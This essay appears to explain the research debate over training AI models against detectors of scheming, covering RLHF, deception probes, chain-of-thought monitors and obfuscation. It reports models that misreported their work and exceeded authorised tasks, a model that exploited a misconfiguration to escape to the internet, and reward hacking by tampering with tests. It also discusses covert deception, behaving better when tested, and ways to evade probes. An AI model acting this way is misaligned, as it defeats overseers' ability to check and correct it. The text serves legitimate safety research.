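# Training AI Systems Against Detectors of Scheming and Misalignment

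## Scheming, detectors and training signals

AI developers build detectors, procedures that score a model or its output for signs that the model lies, cheats or works towards goals its developers do not want. Training against a detector means changing the model so that the detector raises fewer alarms. Researchers disagree about whether this is wise. Fewer alarms may mean that the model behaves better, or only that the detector no longer catches its bad behaviour.

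A recent case shows how the choice arises. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model. Rai (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that in some internal tests the model had not accurately disclosed what it had done, and that it tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, the company planned to reuse the base model in later versions, look for the root cause, and use training that rewards the correct behaviour.

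Suppose a laboratory's detector flags a coding model for claiming to have run tests it never ran. The team can penalise the lie in further training, or discard the model and train another. It can investigate, and perhaps find that flawed training tasks had rewarded the model for false reports. It can also record the alarm, leave the model unchanged and keep monitoring it.

Each of these responses has drawbacks. Discarding a model wastes an expensive training run, and an investigation may find nothing. *When should we train against a scheming monitor?*, an online essay about this dilemma, points out that leaving known misbehaviour in place teaches the developers little more and may be unsafe. Penalising the lie may teach the model to lie in ways the detector misses. It also makes a clean result from that detector less informative, so developers may keep a held-out detector that plays no part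 in training. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, a longer essay on the same problem, lists several milder responses, including dropping flagged samples from the training data and fixing the task that allowed the cheating.

### What counts as scheming

A system is misaligned when its goals differ from what its developers or deployers intend. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), a study of real incidents, defines scheming as misalignment that the system hides by concealing its activities, aims or abilities from the people overseeing it, which excludes open disobedience. *SchemeArena* (2026), a stress test for AI agents, gives its annotators a narrower definition that requires the hidden goal to be a long-term goal of self-protection or gaining power. The broader definition is more useful for decisions about training, because a developer who catches a model hiding an unwanted goal faces much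 the same choice whether or not the goal is power.

The claim that a system is scheming also has several parts. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a critical review of the research, lists three: the system has goals that diverge from human ones, it tends to pursue them on its own, and it knows of the divergence and uses subterfuge to hide it. Most detectors provide evidence for only one of these. For example, a lie detector may establish that a statement is deceptive without revealing any goal behind it.

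A model can make the same false statement for different reasons. Suppose a coding model reports "all tests pass" when they do not. It may have misread the log, which is an honest error. It may have rewritten the tests so that any program passes them, because its training rewarded passing tests. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means scoring well on the reward without doing the intended task. Or it may have planted a weakness in the code for some purpose of its own and written the report to keep reviewers away. Only the last case is clearly scheming. Reward hacking can be done openly, and OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) describes models that wrote "Let's hack" in their reasoning before subverting a task. Reward hacking starts to become scheming when the model conceals what it is doing and why.

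### How training changes a model

A language model uses a very large set of numbers, its weights, to turn a text into probabilities for the next token (a word or piece of a word). Developers usually adjust the weights by gradient descent. A program measures how badly the model did on a batch of examples as a single number, called the loss. It then calculates whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower the loss, and moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. When the model is trained to predict text, the loss is higher the less probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Repeating these steps over an enormous body of text produces a model that writes fluently. Any goals the model has are a by-product of many small corrections, not something a person wrote into the weights.

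In reinforcement learning, the model learns from a score instead of from text to imitate. The model, called the policy in this setting, writes responses to a prompt, and a scoring procedure gives each one a reward. Training then adjusts the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The reward is typically one number for a whole response, and it contains no information about the model's reasons. If a true report and a convincing false one earn the same score, training reinforces them equally.

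For most of what people want from a language model, nobody can write down a scoring rule. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) learns one from human judgements instead. As Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explain, people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, set out the classic version, which produced OpenAI's InstructGPT:

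1. Contractors wrote model answers to prompts, and the researchers trained a language model to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts.
2. Contractors ranked several of the model's outputs for the same prompt, over about 33,000 prompts. From these rankings a second network, the reward model, learned to predict which output a person would prefer.
3. The language model answered about 31,000 further prompts, and reinforcement learning adjusted it to raise the reward model's score.

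The second step rests on a simple formula. If the reward model gives scores $r_1$ and $r_2$ to two answers, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first is

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_1 - r_2)}}$$

Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three gives 95%. Training adjusts the reward model until these predictions fit the recorded choices as closely as possible.

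Liu and colleagues give an example from a public dataset. A user asked who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma"; another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change. The person preferred the second. From that pair alone the reward model cannot tell whether the correct name, the caution or the greater length won the vote. More comparisons narrow this down without ever settling it, and when Ouyang and colleagues tested reward models on labellers whose choices had played no part in training, the models predicted about 70% of the preferences correctly. The score is a proxy, something measurable that stands in for the property people really want. (It also marks down answers that people dislike, which makes it look rather like a detector itself.)

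Pushing hard on a proxy tends to find its errors. For that reason RLHF usually includes a KL penalty, a term that keeps the model's outputs close to those of a reference model, typically the one from the first step. The full objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

Here $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the reference model, $x$ a prompt and $y$ a response. The first term is the average reward. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of $\log\big(\pi(y|x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\big)$ over the responses that $\pi$ writes. It is zero when the two models behave identically. If training raises the probability of a response from 5% to 20%, the logarithm for that response is $\ln 4$, or about 1.39. With $\beta = 0.1$, the response then needs about 0.14 of extra reward to offset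 the penalty.

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), an early application of the penalty to language models, used it partly to keep the policy within the range where the reward model is valid. In one task, the reward was a classifier's estimate of how positive a text sounded, and the paper noted that optimising it without the penalty would lead to incoherent text. The larger $\beta$ is, the closer the model stays to its starting point and the less it can change to increase its reward. The penalty measures only distance from the reference model, so if that model already lies, the penalty helps to preserve the lying.

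### What detectors read

Behaviour-based detectors use only evidence visible from outside the model, such as its answers, its code, the commands it runs and, in some cases, users' reactions. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a method in which reasoning models search users' responses for signs of unknown kinds of misbehaviour. The weakness of behaviour-based detectors is that a lie good enough to fool the reader looks like the truth.

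Transparency-based detectors examine the process that produces a model's output. Some use the chain of thought, the reasoning text that many models write before they answer. A second language model can read this text and flag a stated plan to cheat, so people do not have to check thousands of lines of code. Monitorability is how well misbehaviour can be detected in this way. It depends on the model writing out the relevant reasoning, which it may not do.

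The other source is the model's activations, the numbers that its layers compute while processing a text. Activations change with every input, while the weights stay fixed after training. They come as long lists of numbers, called vectors. The vectors that Liu and colleagues tabulate have 4,096 entries in a small LLaMA model and 12,288 in GPT-3. These numbers are meaningless to a human reader, but they can contain information that the text leaves out. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained a system to translate activation vectors into English. They used it to find cases where Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 apparently believed it was being evaluated but did not say so.

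A probe is a simpler tool: a small classifier that reads one concept, such as deception, from the activations. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, built theirs by logistic regression. They took pairs of truthful and deceptive answers to the same question (in one, a finance chief asks whether anything has gone wrong with an app, and the deceptive answer denies an incident recorded in the app's log) and extracted the activations from a middle layer at the end of each answer. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned coefficient, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability that the answer is deceptive:

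$$D = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot a + b)}}$$

where $a$ is the activation vector and $w$ and $b$ are what the probe has learned. What it has learned is a pattern that goes with deception in its training examples, which need not be deception itself. Cundy and Gleave found that theirs relied partly on the syntax of the answer. Probes for other faults exist too, and Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, the kind of evidence that could help to separate a cheat from an honest mistake.

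Developers combine these methods. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system that uses activation probes first, then a model-based reviewer, automated investigators and finally a human response. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that in September 2026 a model in training exploited a network misconfiguration to reach the live internet. The system flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. Detectors can raise alerts like this one without their outputs being used in the reward.

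### Misses and false alarms

A probe produces a score, and someone must choose the decision threshold above which the score counts as an alarm. The true positive rate is the share of misbehaviour that the detector flags at that threshold, and the false positive rate is the share of innocent cases that it flags.

If 100 of 10,000 responses are lies, a detector with a low threshold might catch 90 of them (a true positive rate of 90%) and wrongly flag 495 of the 9,900 honest responses (a false positive rate of 5%). Only about 15% of its 585 alarms would be real. With a higher threshold, it might catch 60 lies and flag 99 honest responses. Then 38% of the alarms would be real, but 40 lies would get through instead of 10. Cundy and Gleave saw the same trade-off in their detector, whose true positive rate went from about 35% to 99.8% as they let the false positive rate rise from 0 to 25%. They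 expect commercial pressure to favour few false alarms, and so more missed lies.

Both rates describe a detector on a particular set of responses. Training changes the responses, so a rate measured beforehand may not hold afterwards.

### Turning an alarm into a penalty

The simplest way to train against a detector is to subtract its score from the reward:

$$R = R_{\text{task}} - \lambda D$$

$R_{\text{task}}$ is the reward for the task, $D$ is the detector's score, and $\lambda$ sets the weight on that score. Developers can add the KL penalty as before. $D$ can be computed from the answer, the chain of thought or the activations without changing the form of the formula.

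The reward values in Cundy and Gleave's experiment show the incentive this creates. A truthful answer earned 1 point, an undetected lie 2, and a detected lie −1. (Their experiment used the detector to influence the preference labels rather than subtracting its score directly, but the values match a detector that outputs 0 or 1 with $\lambda = 3$.) If the detector catches a share $t$ of lies, a lie earns $2 - 3t$ on average, so honesty earns more on average once $t$ exceeds one third. This calculation assumes that the model keeps telling the same kinds of lie. If it finds a kind that the detector always misses, each such lie earns 2 points, more than a truthful answer. A change like this, where the misbehaviour continues but the detector no longer registers it, is called obfuscation.

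*When should we train against a scheming monitor?* describes the possible results in terms of three models: an aligned model, a weak schemer that the detector catches at least sometimes, and a strong schemer that it does not catch. A penalty can push a weak schemer towards either of the other two, and the detector will flag neither.

A developer deciding whether to use the penalty therefore needs to know whether it removes the fault or hides it, and whether the answer depends on what the detector monitors (behaviour, written reasoning or activations). If some risk of hiding the fault remains, the developer also needs to know when that risk is worth taking.

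## The argument that penalising alarms teaches concealment

The main argument against training on a detector has four premises:

1. The detector is imperfect.
2. Some ways of misbehaving reliably escape it.
3. Training reinforces whatever lowers the detector's score, whether or not the model behaves better.
4. Learning to escape the detector is at least as easy as learning to behave well.

If all four premises are true, penalising alarms tends to produce a model that still misbehaves but no longer sets off the detector, which makes the fault harder for developers to find. The first and third premises are hard to dispute, and most of the disagreement is about the fourth.

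### What Yudkowsky and Mowshowitz wrote

The best-known version of the argument is an item in Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a long list of reasons to expect advanced AI to destroy humanity. Yudkowsky writes that "optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability", because training against a detector of unaligned thoughts partly favours more aligned thoughts and partly favours unaligned thoughts that are harder to detect.

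This describes two pressures that act at once, but doesn't specify their relative strength. Someone could accept all of it and still train against a detector, if they had reason to think the pressure towards better thoughts was much stronger. Yudkowsky, however, expects training against dangerous behaviour in a safe toy setting to produce local patches that would break once the system became far more capable and thought in new ways. He doesn't suggest judging the system by its behaviour instead, because a system that understands its situation can choose its visible outputs to mislead people.

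Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, turned the argument into a rule in 2025. Byrnes (2026) quotes it at length in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*. Suppose an AI produces a final output X by some method M, which people can analyse with a technique T. Under his rule, developers may train on X, but never on M or T. Mowshowitz calls training on T "the Most Forbidden Technique". He argues that developers use T to detect misbehaviour, and that a model trained on T learns to defeat it.

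For a language model, M covers both the chain of thought and the activations, so the rule bars any penalty based on a probe or on a reader of the chain of thought. It allows a penalty for a lie in the final answer, although that also means training against an alarm. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, is more consistent on this point and also objects to training against detectors of bad outputs. Under the rule, anyone can still use T to monitor a model, investigate it or reject it.

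In one respect, the rule is stricter than its rationale requires, because a developer who trains on one of ten unrelated probes may still have nine that work. *The Most Forbidden Technique Is Not Always Forbidden* (2026), a research review, prefers a looser rule from the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo. He sees no strong principled reason to allow training on behaviour but forbid it on the chain of thought. He insists only that developers keep some test of what the model is really thinking and never train on it or anything remotely like it.

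### A worse model and a lost instrument

Yudkowsky warns mainly about what happens to the model, and Mowshowitz mainly about what happens to the detector. Either harm can occur without the other, though people often conflate them.

Suppose 1,000 training runs produce 200 misaligned models and 800 aligned ones. A detector flags 180 of the misaligned models and 40 of the aligned ones. That leaves 780 models with a clean result, of which 20 are misaligned. A developer who sees a clean result can be about 97% sure the model is aligned.

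Now suppose that the developers train every flagged model until the alarms stop. Of the 180 misaligned models they caught, 100 become aligned and 80 learn to hide their misalignment. All 1,000 models now pass, and 100 of them are misaligned. The training has halved the number of misaligned models, but the detector can no longer distinguish them from the safe ones. The chance that a model with a clean result is misaligned has risen from under 3% to 10%.

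Penalising false alarms can make a model's answers worse even if a lie detector still catches lies as often as before. For example, if the detector often flags honest admissions of doubt, the penalty will teach the model to sound certain.

A detector can also fail when nobody trains against it. *The Most Forbidden Technique Is Not Always Forbidden* describes an experiment by Taufeeque and colleagues in which models wrote short Python functions and could see the test that would score them. The reward penalised length, so the most rewarding strategy was to cheat by writing the expected answer into the function. The reward did not use a probe, but general-purpose deception probes still stopped working on these models. Before training, the probes scored a deceptive response above an honest one about 99% of the time. Afterwards they did so between 38% and 66% of the time, where 50% is chance.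 A new probe built from examples of the task still told the two apart perfectly. Keeping a detector out of the reward therefore does not guarantee that it stays accurate, and developers need to recheck it after any substantial training.

The loss of the instrument is an example of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart: when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. Cundy and Gleave treat the evasion of detectors during training as a case of it. A simple way to see why is to split the detector's score into two parts:

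$$D = m + e$$

Here $m$ is how badly the model is behaving and $e$ is the detector's error, which is negative when the detector underrates the misbehaviour. Before training, low scores mostly come from low $m$, because most responses that look honest are honest. A penalty on $D$ pushes down $m + e$. If the score drops from 0.8 to 0.2, the model may have stopped lying, or it may have found a kind of lie that the detector underrates by 0.6. Yudkowsky's two pressures act on $m$ and $e$. Goodhart's law predicts that the score will become less trustworthy, but it does not predict whether $m$ or $e$ will fall more.

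The people running the training see only $D$. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) says that eliminating scheming and teaching a model to conceal it "look the same from the outside". OpenAI ran into this problem in an experiment with Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming. They taught o3 and o4-mini to read and reason about rules against scheming before acting, then counted covert actions, in which a model deliberately withheld or distorted information that mattered to the task. In 26 evaluations unlike the training tasks, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

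The trained models also became better at noticing that they were being tested. Covert actions increased when the researchers removed this recognition from a model's reasoning and decreased when they added it. On conversations that resembled real use, deception fell by only about half, from 31.4% to 14.2%, although OpenAI warns that it measured this differently. So some of the improvement may have come from models behaving well because they noticed they were being tested. This training was milder than what Yudkowsky and Mowshowitz warn about, because it taught principles and did not simply penalise alarms, but the researchers still could not say how much of the improvement was real.

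### How detectors miss

Even good detectors miss some deception. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025) tested probes on a large open model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, in settings where it hid insider trading or deliberately did badly on safety tests. With the threshold set so that 1% of ordinary chat responses raised a false alarm, the probe caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive responses. The researchers still judged its performance insufficient as a robust defence. If a model writes 10,000 deceptive responses during training, a probe with that detection rate misses 100 to 500 of them, and training reinforces any of those that score well on the task. Byrnes accepts that interpretability might one day make bad thoughts impossible to hide, but he thinks this unlikely.

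The second premise also requires the detector's misses to follow a pattern. If a detector misses one lie in twenty purely at random, no style of lying evades it more often than any other, so the model has nothing to learn, and lying still lowers its average reward if the penalty is large enough. Cundy and Gleave's probe, by contrast, relied partly on syntax, so a lie with different syntax might get past it. All known detectors learn from limited examples, so their errors very likely follow some pattern. Before training against a detector, developers can check whether the lies it misses have anything in common.

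*Deep Deceptiveness* raises the harder problem that a system learning more general ways of thinking may combine them in ways that deceive people, although no step looks deceptive in isolation. Suppose a model learns that reviewers approve short reports faster and, separately, that warnings make reports longer, so it starts leaving warnings out. This misleads reviewers, but a probe for deceptive thoughts may have nothing to find.

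On the third premise, the reward does not depend on why a score fell, but the effect of training varies with how the developer uses the score. A developer can add a probe's score to the loss and calculate how each weight affects it, so that training directly changes the activations the probe reads. Or the developer can subtract the score from the reward for a whole response, so that training only changes how likely each response is. Taufeeque and colleagues proved that the usual methods of this second kind put no direct pressure on the model to produce the same response with different activations. The third premise still holds for these methods, because a response that fools the probe earns more reward, but the pressure is less precise.

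### Whether hiding is easier than reform

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, disputes the fourth premise in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*. He points out that gradient descent generally takes the path of least resistance. A detector has to be very robust if a model can do well on a task only by defeating it. If the model can also do well by behaving as intended, the detector only has to be harder to defeat than the intended behaviour is to learn, which Nanda calls "a much lower bar".

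The same detector could teach a model honesty on one coding task and concealment on another. Suppose a model can pass the tests by solving the problem or by tampering with the tests, and a detector penalises tampering. If the problem is easy, the model needs only a little more skill to solve it, while hiding the tampering may take a whole new way of writing code, so even a mediocre detector can lead the model to do honest work. If the problem is impossible, the model can earn the full reward only by hiding its tampering.

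Nanda says that he and his colleagues found some support for this idea in work on CAFT, a method that removes unwanted concepts from a model's activations while it trains. He says he does not know how much harder a probe is to break when the model gets no gradients through it, or whether a new probe would still work on a model trained against an old one. He concludes that researchers should find out.

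Another argument concerns simplicity. *Interpreting the Learning of Deceit* compares a model that simply behaves well with one that has bad aims and pretends to behave well. The second needs everything the first needs, plus the hidden aims and a mechanism for deciding when to act on them. Gradient descent tends to find simpler solutions first. While the pretence is still imperfect, every slip also lowers the reward, so training weakens the parts of the network that produced it.

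The same essay qualifies this by saying that bad behaviour fades unless training keeps giving it chances to earn reward. Reward hacking has many such chances. In the reward scheme that Cundy and Gleave used, an undetected lie earned twice as much as the truth, so each successful lie reinforced lying. The simplicity argument explains why a model would not acquire a secret long-term goal that never earns reward in training much better than it explains why a model would stop cheating on tests.

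The fourth premise therefore depends on the tasks and detectors used, and may be true in one training run and false in the next. Developers can influence whether it holds by removing tasks that no honest model could complete, fixing scoring rules that give extra reward for cheating, and choosing detectors that are hard to fool. A KL penalty may also help if the reference model is honest, because it then penalises strange new ways of lying more than ordinary truthful answers.

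### Catching deception early

Another argument for penalties is that if a model can become a skilled deceiver only by first being a clumsy one, penalising clumsy deception could keep training from ever producing a skilled deceiver. This could work even if the detector would be useless against skilled deception. On this view, a detector only has to work on the models that training could actually pass through, and the best time to use it is early in training.

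Penalising clumsy deception also shows the model what gets caught. OpenAI describes this as a major way attempts to train out scheming can fail, and compares the model to a person who is punished for cheating and only learns to cheat more carefully.

Both outcomes can follow from the same penalty. Take the task rewards from Cundy and Gleave's scheme and subtract twice the score of an imaginary detector:

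| Answer | Task reward | Detector score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful | 1 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Blatant lie | 2 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Hedged lie | 2 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Subtle lie | 2 | 0.2 | 1.6 |

If the model can so far write only blatant and hedged lies, truthful answers earn the most reward, and training moves the model towards them. Once it has settled into truthful answers, the early penalty has worked, because the model rarely lies and has few chances to discover the subtle lie. But a hedged lie also earns more than a blatant one, so if truthful answers are rare at the start, training may first make the lies more hedged. A small further change then produces the subtle lie, which earns more than the truth. The outcome depends on whether the model learns to answer truthfully before it learns to lie subtly, which favours starting from a model that is already mostly honest.

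The amount of later training also matters. Yudkowsky warns that problems suppressed by a first patch may return as a model becomes more capable. *Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique?* compares the process to natural selection. The penalty removes the bad behaviours that the detector catches, further training for capability creates new ones, and the penalty again removes the detectable ones. If each round creates 100 new bad habits and the penalty removes 95, the model has 50 left after ten rounds, all of them undetected. This happens even though no single round taught the model to hide anything. The essay proposes running safety evaluations on the version of the model from before the penalties, and trusting the new version no more than that one.

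Even if the penalties kept a model from ever learning to think about deception, it might still deceive people. As *Thoughts On (Solving) Deep Deception* points out, misleading people is useful for many tasks, if only because it helps a plan get past slow manual checks. A model could learn to mislead people without ever thinking about deception, like the model that drops warnings from its reports. Early penalties on deceptive thoughts would not prevent this, so developers would still have to compare what the model tells people with what is true.

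### A learner with separate beliefs and desires

Steven Byrnes, who studies how brain-like AI might work, agrees with Yudkowsky and Mowshowitz about language models. He thinks straightforward training of these models on interpretability tools is almost certainly a very bad idea. But he argues that a different kind of learner, such as the human brain, might escape the problem.

Byrnes claims that people have an innate reaction to a friend's suffering, even when the friend is far away and they merely believe that the friend is suffering. If that is right, the brain's reward system responds to something inside the brain's learned picture of the world, much like a probe whose output feeds into a reward. By the concealment argument, the brain should learn to represent a friend's suffering in a form that does not set off the reaction. Byrnes thinks that this mostly does not happen, because beliefs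 change when predictions turn out wrong, whereas desires change in response to reward.

As a deliberately simplified model, he treats desires as a set of weights on beliefs:

$$b = f_\theta(s), \qquad V = w \cdot b$$

The belief system, with parameters $\theta$, turns a situation or plan $s$ into a representation $b$. The desires $w$ then give $b$ a value $V$, which is high if the plan is attractive. Suppose a detector reads $b$ and lowers the reward when it finds a deceptive plan. The lower reward changes $w$, so the plan becomes less attractive, but $\theta$ does not change, so the plan still produces the same $b$. The loop, as Byrnes puts it, "doesn't close," because the reward signal never reaches the representations that the detector depends on.

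An ordinary language model does not separate what it knows from what it tends to do. The same weights hold both, and reinforcement learning can change any of them. Even when the reward is a single number and no gradient passes through the probe, the update still reaches the layers that produce the activations, so training meant to change the model's choices can also change what the probe reads.

One reader suggested a simpler explanation for the human case: the brain's readout is bound to be robust because an accurate sense of what others feel is useful for so much else. Byrnes replied that this usefulness only keeps the belief accurate. A person can know that someone is angry and still have learned to avoid the usual reaction by steering their attention. He thinks this happens a lot and makes human kindness less reliable.

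Byrnes also found a gap in his own argument. In a note added in February 2026, he imagined that the belief system already contains two deceptive plans, A, which sets off the alarm, and B, which does not. Reward would not create B, because it cannot change the belief system directly. But if the learner happened to try B, reward would make it more likely to try B again. A plan partway to B might also earn some reward and gradually lead the learner there. So the separation removes the pressure to disguise existing thoughts, but not the pressure to choose thoughts that the detector already misses. He still considers the design less obviously doomed than training a language model on a probe.

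To copy this arrangement in a neural network, developers would need separate parameters for beliefs and desires. They would have to train the belief parameters on predictions alone and let the detector-based reward change only the desire parameters. The desire part would also have to stay simple. In Byrnes's model it only assigns values, but a large network in its place might learn to plan, and a detector that monitors the beliefs would miss that planning.

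A participant in the discussion of his essay suggested gradient routing, a technique that restricts which parameters a given training signal can change. Nobody knows whether today's networks contain separate parameters for beliefs and desires. Developers might have to build in the separation from the start of training, which might reduce performance. Even then, a model's desires would affect what it does and what data it encounters, and that data would shape its beliefs. The reward could therefore still affect the beliefs indirectly.

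## Whether RLHF already trains against a behaviour-based detector

Developers of chatbots already do something that looks a lot like training against a detector. When a human rater or a reward model gives a dishonest answer a low score, RLHF changes the model so that it gets fewer low scores. If that is acceptable, it is hard to see why penalising a probe's alarms should be wrong in principle. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

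1. A rater or reward model that marks down dishonest or harmful output is a detector of misalignment.
2. RLHF changes a model so that this detector marks it down less.
3. RLHF is acceptable.
4. Therefore, training against a misalignment detector is not wrong as such.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but it only rebuts a blanket ban on training against detectors. It does not show that any particular detector is safe to train against. Some researchers also reject the claim that RLHF is acceptable, although almost all developers accept RLHF in practice.

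A reward model is also a poor detector, because its score mixes honesty with length, style and everything else that people like or dislike. A developer who trains on it therefore loses less ability to detect misbehaviour than one who trains on a dedicated lie detector. However, RLHF may make the human judgement behind the reward model a less reliable check. Reading a model's output is the most basic way for people to find out that something is wrong with it, and RLHF trains the model to make a good impression on such readers.

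Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model on written principles, fits the same pattern. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* describes the original version, in which researchers started with prompts that had previously drawn harmful answers from a model. The model criticised and revised its answers according to randomly chosen principles, then learned to imitate the final revisions. Researchers then used reinforcement learning with a reward model that scored helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. They trained the reward model on human labels for helpfulness, but for harmlessness a language model replaced the human rater as the detector, judging which of two answers was less harmful.

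Character training, which aims to give a model particular traits, is a less clear example of training against a detector. In a public method called Open Character Training, a stronger model writes answers using a description of the desired character. The model being trained writes its own answers without the description, and is then trained to favour the stronger model's answers. Later, it is trained to imitate its own reflections on its values and conversations between two copies of itself. These steps use a proxy for good character, but none of them flags bad behaviour. The method treats the trained model's answer as worse than the stronger model's whether or not it contains a fault. It also doesn't score new answers as the model tries them out, so the model has little chance to discover a lie that would go undetected.

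### Wentworth's case against RLHF

John Wentworth accepts the parallel and concludes that RLHF is a mistake too. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), he imagines a software executive who pays developers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The developers fix some errors but also make the software fail silently, so the dashboard improves while the customers' experience gets worse. He expects RLHF to fix some problems in AI systems and make the rest harder to see. Engineers usually improve a design by trying it, seeing what goes wrong and fixing that. Wentworth calls RLHF "uniquely terrible" because it interferes with seeing what goes wrong.

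This can happen even when the model is weak and does not intend to deceive anyone. Raters systematically overlook certain mistakes, so training favours answers with mistakes of that kind. Raters also fail to look for some faults at all. In another of Wentworth's examples, someone asks an AI to design a cheap fusion generator that can be built in a garage. The design works, and the person shares it online without ever asking whether the generator could easily be turned into a bomb. A rater who checked only that the generator worked would have given the design full marks.

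A commenter objected that Wentworth treats this process of trial and correction as either working or failing. If it can work to varying degrees, the commenter argued, RLHF might fix enough problems to turn a bad outcome into a good one. Wentworth replied that companies will train away visible problems anyway, because customers complain and engineers file bug reports, so alignment researchers add almost nothing by working on RLHF. He also thinks trial and correction will almost certainly fail to align AI with human-level general abilities.

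That reply is about how researchers should spend their time. A developer with a flagged model cannot tell from it, or from the story of the executive, whether training will fix more faults than it hides. But the story does suggest a remedy: the executive could read customer complaints, which do not affect anyone's bonus.

Other researchers think trial and correction is going well. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his AI safety job because he saw no point in more speculative alignment work. He argues that developers can fail many times and learn from their mistakes. Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, makes a similar point about improving safeguards step by step along with the models.

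The economics blogger Nicholas Decker compares this process to aviation safety, where engineers remove one cause of crashes after another. Wentworth worries that a model's faults, unlike metal fatigue, become harder to see because people look for them. Astral Codex Ten's *Nicholas Decker In Hell* replies to Decker with a parable in which slow, incompetent demons enslave him and beat him whenever they catch him making a mistake or trying to escape. He learns to avoid both, but the beatings give him no reason to want what the demons want.

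The parable assumes a captive who had his own goals before the punishments began. Much of the dispute is about whether a language model resembles him. Garriga-Alonso argues that models now understand human values fairly well because they first learned from human text. That helps, but a model could understand what people want without wanting it too, just as the captive understands what the demons want without sharing their goals.

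### Nanda's charge of a double standard

Neel Nanda also accepts the parallel, but he would allow both kinds of training if the evidence supports them. In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, he warns against an "isolated demand for rigor", which means holding one idea to a stricter standard than its rivals. He argues that all training puts pressure on some proxy for good behaviour. By convention, developers may train on a model's behaviour but not on its chain of thought, and few train on its internals. Nanda sees no fundamental reason to treat internals differently from behaviour, and thinks the answer depends on facts that researchers have not yet established.

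He does not claim that training on probes must be safe because RLHF is. In the discussion below the post, he points out that a final answer and a chain of thought both look like ordinary model output at first glance, yet training on one turned out to be very different from training on the other. This example shows that similar-looking detectors can respond differently to training, which supports testing each one separately and weakens any quick inference from RLHF to probes.

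Nanda also doubts that developers would lose much if training broke their tools for reading models' internals. When he wrote the post, he did not trust any existing lie detector, and he regarded Anthropic's use of interpretability in its safety assessments as experimental. This argument is weaker now that OpenAI's monitoring relies on activation probes, because a developer that breaks such probes may lose a tool it already uses.

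### Schoen's appeal to held-out detectors

Bronson Schoen, in a comment on Nanda's post, denies that there is a double standard. His concern is whether developers still have a held-out detector, one they haven't trained against. If they train on behaviour, they can still check the reasoning text that came before it and the activations underneath. If they train directly on the activations and the bad behaviour disappears, they may only have taught the model to disguise its activations, and they have no deeper signal left to check. On this view, RLHF is tolerable because it leaves the reasoning and activation detectors held out.

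Nanda replied that "held out detector" could refer to many ways of reading a model's internals. If training breaks a simple probe, a more complex one may still work, and so may a probe for another concept or a system that describes activations in words. If so, RLHF has no special status, and whether any training is safe depends on how much the remaining detectors can still catch.

Schoen's defence of RLHF also assumes that other detectors still work after training on behaviour, which may not be true. Training on outputs can also change the reasoning text, and Taufeeque and colleagues found that deception probes stopped working on models whose reward had never included a probe. Training on behaviour probably damages probes less than training on the probes themselves, but a team that uses RLHF and then judges the result only by how good the answers look gets no benefit from Schoen's distinction.

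Schoen also objects that, in his experience, laboratories assume a useful technique does not cause obfuscation until somebody shows that it does. He calls this burden of proof "inverted" and notes that OpenAI had to write a whole paper to show that penalising the chain of thought can hide misbehaviour. Nanda thinks outsiders could easily run the necessary experiments, but he says showing obfuscation would not be enough. Critics would also have to show either that the technique fails at its job or that the tool it breaks was worth keeping. Under his standard, a little-used detector would get little protection, even if it might have become important later.

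### Whether a reward model is a probe

A commenter on Nanda's post sees even less difference between the two kinds of training, arguing that a reward model with a linear head is "basically just a probe". A linear head is a final step that takes a weighted sum of the activations, as a simple probe does. Developers have used such reward models for years, and the commenter saw no sign that this had done anything very bad to interpretability.

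The arithmetic is indeed almost the same. Let $x$ be the prompt, $y$ the response, $\theta$ the weights of the model in training and $\phi$ the weights of the reward model. Then

$$r = u \cdot h_\phi(x,y) + c, \qquad D = \sigma\big(w \cdot a_\theta(x,y) + b\big)$$

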